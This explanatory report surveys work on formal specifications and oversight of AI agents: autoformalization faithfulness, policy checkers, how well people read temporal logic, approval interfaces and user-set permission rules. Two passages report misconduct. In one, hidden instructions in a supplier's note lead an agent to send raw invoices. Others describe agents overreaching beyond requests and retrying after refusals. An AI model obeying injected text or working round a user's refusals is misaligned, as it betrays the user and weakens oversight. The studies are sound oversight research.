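ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications too. It had hoped to demonstrate a way to deploy AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." This is a serious problem for gatekeepers, since they restrain only the AI systems that people put behind them. Tegmark and Omohundro would need global hardware standards to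 close that gap.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely" and shifts the focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, is a precedent because it withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

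By November 2026, ARIA was putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann had taken over as director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser.

The new focus is on software and hardware, where the critics also expected proofs to work best. But ARIA attributes the shift to the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that world models failed. The broader claim about the physical world remains mostly untested. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists theorists developing languages for modelling many fields in ways that safely overestimate what could happen. Ammann hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the programme is due to end in 2027.

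The thesis also gives more attention to where specifications come from. Ammann, like Tolmach and Klaus, expects specifications and assumptions to become the main thing people have to check. ARIA is therefore funding tools to help people articulate what they want, including when their knowledge is tacit or spread across several people. Another part of the programme covers how to combine the preferences of everyone a system affects, and how to show that a proof applies to the system actually in use, a problem Dickson also raised.

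Collecting that knowledge can take a lot of work even in an established industry. For one of the programme's earlier projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 professionals.

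## Whether the formal text says what the person meant

Most people who delegate work to agents will say what they want in ordinary language, and a model will translate it into a formal specification. Monitors, verifiers and gatekeepers can only enforce that translation, so they also enforce its mistakes.

### No answer key

Nobody can check a specification against an intention the way a bilingual reader can check a translation against the original, because the intention exists only in a person's head. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) describes the intention as a set U of all the programs the person would accept. A user who can't read programs can't tell whether a given program is in U, and a computer can't check this for them because it has no access to U.

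Their example is the request "create a file at /some/path". It doesn't mention the file's contents, its owner or who may read it, though the user probably has preferences about some of these. If S is the set of programs that satisfy a perfect translation of the request, then:

U ⊆ S

S also contains programs the user would reject, such as one that lets everyone read a private file, and the request doesn't rule them out.

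The intent gap therefore has two parts. People lose some of their meaning when they put it into words, and a model can lose more when it translates the words into logic. Studies of autoformalization mostly measure the second loss, because researchers can compare the formula with the written text.

### Measuring a specification before any code exists

Since only the user can say whether a specification is right, researchers need a substitute for asking about everything. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, uses examples of inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is sound on these examples if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, Lahiri alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

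completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried

Neither measurement needs a program. Take again the task of finding the largest refund in a list. For refunds of $40, $15 and $60, the correct answer is 60, and the wrong answers to try could be 40, 59, 61 and 100:

| Answer | "No refund is larger than the answer" | The same, plus "the answer is one of the refunds" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
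| 40 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 59 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 61 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Completeness | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |

Both specifications accept 60, so both are sound on this example.

The completeness score depends on which wrong answers someone tries. If all four had been below 60, the weaker specification would have scored 1 as well. Lahiri's tool mostly altered outputs at random, such as by adding a small number or dropping an item from a list. In the 2026 paper, Lahiri writes that the altered outputs should reflect mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. A score below 1 can also be a false alarm, because some tasks have several correct answers and an altered output may be one of them.

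A computer can run a simple specification directly, but not always one that contains "for every x". Lahiri therefore uses Dafny to try to prove that the specification holds for one particular input and output. Dafny may fail to find a proof even when the specification does hold. Lahiri still treats a failure as strong evidence that the specification rejects the output, because Dafny has already proved almost the same statement for the correct output.

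### The "common elements" case

GPT-4 wrote one of the specifications that Lahiri tested, for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. With *a* and *b* for the arrays and *r* for the result, its main condition was:

for every x: x ∈ r ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

A second condition prevented *r* from containing repeats. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this specification, because "implies" restricts what may be in *r* but doesn't require *r* to contain anything. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", their highest grade. This is an easy mistake to make, because the formula reads like a definition of common elements.

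In Lahiri's test, the arrays were [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], and the correct result was [4,5]. The specification accepted [4,5] and rejected [6], which is in only one array. But it also accepted [4] and [5], and its completeness score was 0.6. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" repairs it:

for every x: x ∈ r ⇔ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

Now *r* must contain 5 because both arrays do, so [4] and the empty list fail, and only [4,5] and [5,4] pass.

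The same mistake would be easy to make with the manager's outage refunds. "Every customer who gets a refund was affected" works as a limit, but an agent that refunds nobody satisfies it. A formal goal must also require a refund for every affected customer.

Lahiri applied the test to 64 specifications, and the scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels. At least two other "strong" specifications were too weak. The test also exposed errors in the examples, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. People write the examples too, so a failed test doesn't always mean the specification is wrong.

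### How faithful model-written specifications are

In an early success, models wrote postconditions from natural-language descriptions of what code should do. According to Lahiri, these caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. Some of those bugs had been missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from program runs and so has no information about what the program should do. The models were from GPT-4's time, so the figure doesn't describe current ones.

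*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 581 problems from programming contests. A specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Contestants had written many of the hidden tests to break each other's programs, so these tests covered unusual cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%.

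GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should have on 76.6% of the problems, so on almost a fifth of the problems they failed only because they also accepted something wrong. Enforcing a specification with this fault gives no warning, because it blocks no correct work.

Models can apparently write a correct program for a problem without being able to write a correct specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. Part of the difference may be because the specification language is much rarer than Python. But the result is a reason to doubt that a model that codes well will also write good specifications.

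In mathematics, small changes can make a formal statement trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on certain sets reaches a highest value, which means there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. If a translation swaps the order, the statement becomes that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high. This is always true, since x can be y itself, but Lean still accepts it. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of the translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way.

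The newest models seem to do much better. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 227 university-level statements. It counted a translation as faithful if it was valid Lean and two other models graded it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% counted as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections.

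Later, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83% with a single attempt and no tools, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. A closer review found only 4 real errors among their 54 rejected translations and attributed most of the other rejections to the judge. That suggests a very low error rate, but nobody reviewed the translations the judge had accepted. Opus 5.5 also took part in the review, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

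One of the GPT-5.2 agent's errors came from the word "inverse", which has a different meaning in Lean. The original statement was that a nonempty set of matrices must contain the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's library assigns them the inverse 0 so that every matrix has one. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every condition without containing the identity, which makes the translated statement false. A customer-service specification could go wrong in the same way if its definition of `refund` included store credit and the manager's didn't.

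Letting a model revise a translation until a checker accepts it can also change the translation's meaning. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages, the number of valid translations rose from 54 to 203. Of these, faithful ones rose from 45 to 127 and unfaithful ones from 9 to 76. The feedback helped overall, but it made the checker's approval much weaker evidence that a translation was faithful.

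Textbook theorems are also far more precise than most requests. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested five models on real legal contracts, which leave much unstated, and found that the models added assumptions that weren't in the text. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but it becomes part of the specification without anyone having agreed to it.

### Amazon's policy checker

Company policies are closer to what people delegate to agents. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon service that translates a company's written policy into logic and uses it to check a chatbot's answers. Language models translate each answer into premises and a conclusion, for example "the customer is over 65" and "the customer gets a discount". They do this three times, and a solver checks whether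 the translations agree. The service approves the answer only if they agree and the conclusion follows from the policy.

In a revised version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, which is different from the soundness of a specification. The service made 1,689 decisions about answers to questions on policy documents, and 10 were wrong approvals:

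1 − 10 ÷ 1,689 = 99.4%

As An and colleagues recognise, a service that never approved anything would score 100%, so the share of correct answers approved also matters. The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%) and gave the rest verdicts such as "ambiguous" or "could be true or false".

Someone who relies on an approval probably cares most about how often approvals are wrong. In this test, 10 of 179 were wrong, or about one in 18, which sounds much less reassuring than 99.4%. A third of the answers in the test were wrong, and the share of wrong approvals would be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes.

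An and colleagues think withholding approval is a good trade-off in regulated industries, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the customer to a person. That seems right for a question about a discount, but withholding approval from most correct actions would make the service hard to use for an agent that has to act by a deadline.

People can improve the translated policy. An and colleagues had someone spend several hours correcting the translated rules for an airline's refunds. In a test of 62 statements, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct statements approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, though about two-thirds of the statements may have influenced the corrections. Some of the work was deciding what the policy meant. For example, the policy offered possible refunds for delays of at least five hours but didn't specify whether passengers who flew anyway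 could claim.

### When translations agree

Requiring three matching translations reduced the service's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also nearly halved the share of correct answers it approved. Checking for agreement filters out errors that vary from one translation to the next. The remaining 10 wrong approvals may have come from misreadings that all three translations shared, or from errors in the translated policy, which nobody had corrected in this test.

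If three translators each misread a sentence 10% of the time, independently, all three will misread it only 0.1% of the time. If they share the same misreading, all three will be wrong 10% of the time and still agree with each other. Real models fall between these two cases, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the errors of different models are correlated. For example, five translations of "remove duplicates" could all keep one copy of each number and all be wrong.

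In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. After repairs, the rules that still failed the check had changed meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as those that passed, according to an automatic comparison of the English texts. About 16% of the passing rules had also changed meaning.

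That comparison was unreliable. When one author read 25 of the translations, none was badly wrong. There were minor errors in 1 of the 14 that had passed the check and 3 of the 11 that had failed. This supports the method, though the sample is tiny.

The round-trip check misses an omission that carries through every translation. Suppose the request is "refund everyone whose login failed, unless they already received a credit". If the first formal translation drops the exception, the English version made from it becomes "refund everyone whose login failed". The second formal translation then matches the first, so the solver finds them equivalent.

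### Translating back into prose

Comparing the English version with the original request would catch that omission. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, do this with two models. The first describes the formal text in English without seeing the request. The second compares this description with the request. One of their examples is a contract for removing the first item from an array:

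a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]

This removes the last item, although the request was to remove the first, and the error is easy to miss because the text looks plausible. The first model described it as keeping everything except the last item, and the second model detected that this didn't match the request.

The first model has to work without the request because its description might otherwise reflect the request rather than the formal text. When Amster and colleagues showed it the request, the share of faulty specifications the method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

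They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts in four languages. Its average accuracy on faithful and faulty pairs was 88% to 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that was simply shown both texts and 83% to 89% for a single model with better instructions. Most of the gain over the better-instructed model came from fewer false alarms. The method caught slightly more of the faulty Dafny contracts than that model did, but fewer of the faulty Lean statements (88.4% compared with 95.9%).

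The benefit also shrinks with better models. With the strongest judge tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version of the method that also gave the judge the formal text did no better than a single call with good instructions. The method still provides a check that a verifier can't, since all 182 faulty Dafny contracts in the test passed verification.

As translators improve, most of a checker's alarms will be false. Suppose a checker misses 10% of faulty specifications and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 300 of 1,000 specifications are faulty, it raises 340 alarms, of which 270 are real. If only 10 are faulty, it raises 108 alarms, of which 9 are real. Zhang and colleagues use this calculation to explain why so few of the newest models' rejected translations were actually faulty. A reviewer who found that nearly all the alarms were false might stop checking them carefully.

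### Showing people concrete cases

Another approach is to find a case that the specification handles in a surprising way and show it to the user. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a park gives seniors a discount on its fee in the low season. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough, which matches the normal calculation of $35.75 with tax. But the solver finds that the senior can get in by buying $15 of park credit for $9. This reduces the discount but brings the total to about $35.34.

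This shows that the chatbot's answer is wrong under the rules as written. The result might also surprise the park's manager, who may never have meant the credit scheme to make entry cheaper. Reading the rules one at a time would probably not have revealed that it does.

TiCoder also has users judge concrete cases. In Lahiri's example, the program should find the elements two lists share, and the user decides whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The user says no, so the result shouldn't contain repeats. Another way to generate cases is to look for a trivial program that satisfies the specification. Amster and colleagues mention AlphaVerus, a system that tries to write such programs. For the "common elements" specification, such a program would return an empty list.

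Generated cases can't reveal a condition that the formal language has no term for, such as "already received a credit". Amrollahi and colleagues found that the vocabulary for the Texas rules sometimes lacked a term that a rule needed, so the model used an approximate substitute.

### A wrong formula and a misread request

The airline's refund policy began by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section made an exception for passengers the airline had refused to board. The automatic translation included both rules without connecting them, and the solver reported a contradiction. An English policy with the same conflict might have gone unnoticed for years.

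If the translation had left out the exception, there would have been no contradiction to find. A system enforcing the translated policy would have refused every passenger the exception covered, and its log would have shown no violations. An agent working from the English text would probably have missed the exception only occasionally.

The formal mistake would harm more people, but it would be easier to find and fix. All the complaints would be about the same thing, and correcting one rule would stop them. Occasional misreadings look like unrelated accidents, and rewording the policy may not prevent the next one. The difference is smaller when a company uses one model for every customer, because the model may make the same misreading every time. The company would then have a consistent mistake but no line of text to correct.

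The damage a wrong formula does also depends on its role. A limit that is too loose leaves the agent's own judgment in place, so it is mostly a problem if people rely on it and stop checking. They may not notice the error for a long time, because customers don't complain about refunds that are too large. He et al. found gaps in Soteria's formulas only when they audited the results. A limit that is too strict overrides the agent even when the agent is right, but customers will soon complain. A wrong formal goal seems the most dangerous, because the agent works towards it and a verifier can then certify that a program does what the manager asked even if it refunds nobody.

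## Whether people can write and check formal specifications

Requiring formal specifications protects people only if they, or someone acting for them, can tell a right specification from a wrong one. Researchers have often assumed that people can. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, but none had tested the claim on anyone besides the authors.

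### Judging a robot's rules in advance

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran such a test with 62 people. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, where the blue team had to fetch a flag and carry it home without running into a red player. They also saw a specification for blue's moves in signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to operators like "always" and "eventually". They had to decide whether blue would always win if it followed the specification, could follow it and still lose, or couldn't follow it at all.

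Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some in English and some as decision trees. Most preferred the English, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats, so the symbols weren't the main difficulty. The specifications were at most the equivalent of a paragraph long, which Siu told MIT News (2023) is much shorter than in any real system.

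Participants did well on specifications that guaranteed a win, but they were usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. For example, a specification might require blue to reach the flag and return home, but not forbid squares with a red player on them. Blue would win on some routes that satisfy it and lose on others. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone reviewing an airline's cancellation rules could make the same mistake by imagining only an honest agent that follows them, and overlooking one that upgrades a ticket to make it cancellable.

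Greater familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident in their answers, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The game was new to everyone, and Siu points out that even experts don't usually practise this kind of checking. A manager who has handled refunds for years might do better with refund rules. A reviewer could also have a model checker search for a losing plan, though somebody would first have to define "losing" formally. Siu wouldn't give up on formal specifications as explanations, but thinks researchers need to work much harder on presenting them.

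### Misreading temporal logic

People have to understand what a specification means before they can judge whether it is good enough. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, a notation for rules like "no refund before approval". They started the project after a robotics talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

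They asked students on a logic course, and researchers who already knew the notation, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

One formula that people often misread was about a red light:

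Red → after(after(after(Red)))

Here "after" means "in the next step". The formula means that if the light is on at the start, it is also on three steps later. Eight of the 57 students, four of the researchers and four of the 11 students thought it applied whenever the light is on, but that meaning would require "always" in front of the formula.

An agent's rules could easily contain the same trap. Suppose a company wants the agent to notify a manager straight after any refund, and the formula is:

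refund → after(notify)

Without "always", the formula applies only to the first step of the session. If the agent begins by looking up an order, it can then issue any number of refunds without notifying anyone. A manager who reads the formula as if it said "always" would approve it.

Writing caused different mistakes. When the task was to express that the light is on in exactly one step, some participants wrote a formula that, for refunds, would be:

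eventually(refund ∧ after(always(¬refund)))

Ten refunds satisfy this, because "eventually" can refer to the tenth, but people can easily misread it as "there is one refund and then no more". Twelve of the 57 students made this kind of mistake, and so did some of the researchers.

Language models can now do most of the writing of formal specifications, so people are left to read them, and even researchers were wrong about one time in seven when they did. Greenman and colleagues used abstract questions, and most of their participants came from one university's course. People who work with a formula every day and have software to test it would probably catch more mistakes, but the software won't catch a mistake that the program and the formula share.

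### Accepting and rejecting examples

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside a specification, and asking them to pick the right specification from several instead of judging a single one. TiCoder does something similar for code. It generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, asks the user about the output and discards the programs that don't match the answer.

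Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Lahiri, who worked on both papers, later described them as professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. In each task, participants had to find the one correct program among five:

| Help from TiCoder | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load (out of 100) |
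|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Two examples to accept or reject | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Two examples that need an output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, and so are both reductions in mental load. The differences in time are not.

One task shows why supplying an output was harder. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list [1,2,4,6], everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer, half gave 3, and TiCoder discarded the correct program because its output didn't match theirs. Some of the people who accepted 0 might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. But they didn't accept every proposal, since everyone in another task rejected both proposed outputs, which were wrong.

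The experiment favoured TiCoder in some ways. It used only three short tasks, and Fakhoury and colleagues had chosen examples that would eliminate at least one faulty program. The user's answers also cover only the inputs in the examples. In a larger test, a simulated user who never made mistakes answered the questions. GPT-4-32k's top suggestion was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. In most of the remaining failures, none of the model's 100 candidates was right, so no question could have helped.

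Examples would work well for the manager's outage refunds. The manager could answer "This customer never tried to log in. Should they get a refund?" in a few seconds, without knowing any formal logic. Judging an example that covers an agent's whole working day would take much longer.

### Formal rules in plain words

A tool can also spare people the notation by translating it back into English. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool much like *U-Define*. The tool fits the user's rules to templates in temporal logic and displays each rule in English with a checkbox. The user ticks the correct ones, asks for new versions of the others and uses a slider to set how strict each rule should be.

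Twelve people tried the tool on tasks such as escorting a quarrelling family to a counselling room without leaving certain pairs alone together. They rated the plans as better, and the tool as more useful and satisfying, when they could confirm the rules. Without that step, five gave up after one or two attempts because the tool had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it. People can therefore spot some mistranslations, but the study measured participants' ratings, not how many wrong rules they caught.

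Even a clear English sentence can hide a wrong formula. One of VeriPlan's templates is for the rule that nobody may cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed. Slightly shortened, the paper's formula is:

always(¬brown U mix)

The rule should apply once, from the beginning. Putting "always" in front makes it apply again from every step, so the cook may brown the meatballs only while someone is mixing ingredients. A cook who saw only the English sentence would have no reason to object.

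Four participants also didn't understand what the sliders' percentages did. VeriPlan is less likely to check a rule with a lower setting, so it may not check a safety rule that someone sets to 70%. One participant gave that setting to a hospital rule against moving without an escort, and described this as a way of negotiating.

Councilman and colleagues designed a formal language for users to read directly. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs for Ansible, which sets up and manages remote computers. Suppose a user wants to copy every `.war` file from a remote computer to the controller, the computer that runs Ansible. The formal version is:

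`copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup`

The language uses the words "remote" and "controller" to specify which computer each location is on. A request to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" doesn't specify this, and all six models the researchers tried chose a reading the researchers hadn't intended. The language also leaves out details that a user couldn't judge. For example, the user reads "install numpy", and a database supplies the package name, `python3-numpy` on Debian.

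In a test of 1,260 programs, Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct ones and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. But the researchers wrote the formal requests themselves, and the test did not measure whether users understood the language.

Wording that resembles English can also suggest conditions that the formal version doesn't contain. One request was to create a file if it didn't already exist. Most people would assume that an existing file should stay as it is, but the formal request didn't cover that case, so Astrogator accepted four programs that overwrote the file. It also accepted 49 programs that copied a file from the wrong computer, because the result would be right if both computers had the same file. Astrogator can list such assumptions for the user to reject, but this gives the user more to check. Greenman and colleagues found a similar problem with the word "after". In English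 it connects two events, and some students used it that way, but in the software it applies to only one. They recommend renaming it `next_state`, which is less natural but harder to misunderstand.

### Approving one action at a time

People can also avoid writing specifications by approving each action as it comes up. They then have to recognise bad actions, and whether they can depends a lot on what the approval request shows them.

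*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoices.

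Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
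| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The summary, which showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, may have helped more than the log, but with 20 people per interface the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

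Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions, which cut unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that once someone has written a rule such as "summary totals only" in a form that a machine can check, a monitor will enforce it more reliably than a person clicking "approve".

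### Approval fatigue

Hossain's volunteers made only 12 decisions each, but people who use agents for real work may see hundreds of requests in a session. They tend to pay less attention as they see more requests, which researchers call approval fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers became much less likely to reject a dangerous command as a session went on.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

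An approval is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, without trusting the agent any more than before. A tool that turned past approvals into standing rules could permanently allow actions that a user approved only because they were tired. Refusals can be unclear too. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent kept trying other approaches, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Unlike a refusal, which stops one action, a rule can also cover the alternatives.

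### Rules that people set for themselves

Setting rules in advance should mean fewer approval requests and leave people more attention for those that remain. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on a model's automatic review, and some set their own rules. The rules were about as simple as a formal specification can be. Participants who set them chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

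The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the automatic review. They saw 11 requests instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting rules.

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The three groups' systems differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them.

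Choosing "ask" was often sensible. The agent's task required deleting something, so "never delete" would have blocked necessary work, while "always allow" would also have permitted the overreach. A better rule might be "never delete a file that the agent didn't create", but people couldn't express it with the four categories. They might commit to rules more often if the choices matched the distinctions they care about, although someone would have to work out those distinctions first.

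### Leaving it to trained people

People could rely on trained intermediaries for specifications, just as most people sign leases that someone else wrote. In Greenman and colleagues' study, the researchers made roughly 40% fewer writing mistakes than the students. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work on Z, another formal language, in which years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did. A short course doesn't seem to be enough. In another study that Siu and colleagues cite, students on a specification course got 89% of questions about symbols right, but only 63% of those about incomplete operations.

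Siu's experiment gives a reason not to simply trust experts, because the confidence of its 13 participants familiar with formal methods didn't indicate when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues think useful training might come from auditing, quality assurance and law, where people look for ways to break rules. An intermediary can also spend hours on a rule, run automated tests of it and ask a colleague to find a loophole. Even so, Soteria's researchers published at least one airline rule that was looser than the airline's policy.

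Intermediaries seem most useful for rules that many people share, like a bank's limits on payments. But a specialist who works for the bank may write rules that protect the bank better than its customers, so customers might need a regulator or a consumer group to check the rules. For a one-time request, like the manager's outage refunds, a specialist could write the formula but would still have to ask the manager what it should mean, such as whether customers who never tried to log in should get their money back.

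## When a formal requirement repays its cost

Specialists cost money, so whether it is worth paying them to write a specification depends partly on how often the company will use it. Legislatures face a similar question when they decide how much of a law to spell out in advance.

### Rules and standards

A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, because the legislature decides in advance what counts as too fast. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was unreasonable after someone has driven. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. Rules cost more to write, since someone has to gather the facts and choose an answer before any case arises, but standards cost more to apply, since drivers have to guess what a court would decide and courts have to work out the answer case by case.

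If similar cases come up often, working out the answer once and writing a rule takes less effort than deciding each case separately. If a case may never come up, the effort of writing a rule for it could be wasted. Kaplow also expects people to comply more often with rules, because they can find out what a rule requires before they act.

Formal limits on agents are rules in Kaplow's sense, while "be generous to loyal customers" is a standard. But "never refund more than $200" is also a rule, and it is written in English. Kaplow's argument therefore supports settling common questions in advance, but not necessarily in a formal language. Formalising a rule is worth the extra effort only if machine enforcement prevents enough mistakes.

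Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates how detailed a law should be from when someone supplies the detail. A refund rule can be a single cap, which takes little work to formalise, or forty clauses about fares and delays, which take much more.

Language models reduce both of Kaplow's costs. A model can apply a vague refund policy in seconds, so a rule saves much less labour than it would in a court. Models can also draft rules, and people wrote each set of Soteria's formulas in only a few hours. The choice now depends more on how many mistakes each approach causes and how serious they are.

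### A simple model

Suppose a company already has a written policy in English and is deciding whether to add a formal specification that a monitor enforces. Each time the agent does the task, the specification may prevent a harmful misreading, but it may also block an action that was fine. The company gains if:

N × [(p₀ − p₁) × H − b × B] > C

Here is the calculation for a year of ordinary refunds and for one unusual decision, in which an agent negotiates to buy a bankrupt supplier before its factory closes. The numbers are invented for illustration.

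| | Refunds | Buying the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| C, cost of writing, reviewing and updating the specification | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| N, number of uses | 50,000 | 1 |
| p₀, chance of a harmful misreading without it | 0.4% | 5% |
| p₁, chance of a harmful misreading with it | 0.1% | 4% |
| H, harm from a misreading | $80 | $2,000,000 |
| b, chance of wrongly blocking an action | 1% | 10% |
| B, cost of a wrongly blocked action | $5 | $100,000 |
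| Harm avoided | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of blocked actions | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Gain or loss after paying C | +$3,500 | −$5,000 |

The formal specification saves 19 cents per refund, so it repays its cost after about 31,600 refunds. A shop with 2,000 refunds a year would save only $380 and should probably stick to English, unless it can copy another shop's rules.

Using a specification many times doesn't repay its cost if it wrongly blocks too many actions. If it wrongly blocked 5% of refunds, those blocks would cost $12,500, more than the harm avoided, and every additional refund would add to the loss.

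C is easy to underestimate. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that reviewing a specification is the laborious step people most often skip, even though a specification can contradict itself or omit what happens when something fails. Outdated specifications also cause trouble, because an agent may try to obey both the code and a design document that describes parts of the program that no longer exist.

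### Why high stakes don't settle the matter

In this example, a misreading during the purchase does 25,000 times as much harm as a misread refund, but the specification still isn't worth writing. High stakes justify a specification only if it prevents the mistake. A company that has never bought a bankrupt supplier may not know which conditions to write down, so the specification in the table prevents only one misreading in five.

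High stakes can also increase the harm done by blocking an action. If a monitor wrongly blocks a refund, the customer has to go to a member of staff, but if it wrongly blocks a deposit, the company could lose the factory.

Higher stakes sometimes make the specification worth writing. If the harm from a misreading and the cost of a blocked action both doubled, the company would gain $5,000 by writing it. But if the specification reduced misreadings by only half a percentage point, the harm avoided would be no greater than the cost of blocked actions, so raising both in proportion would never cover the cost of writing it.

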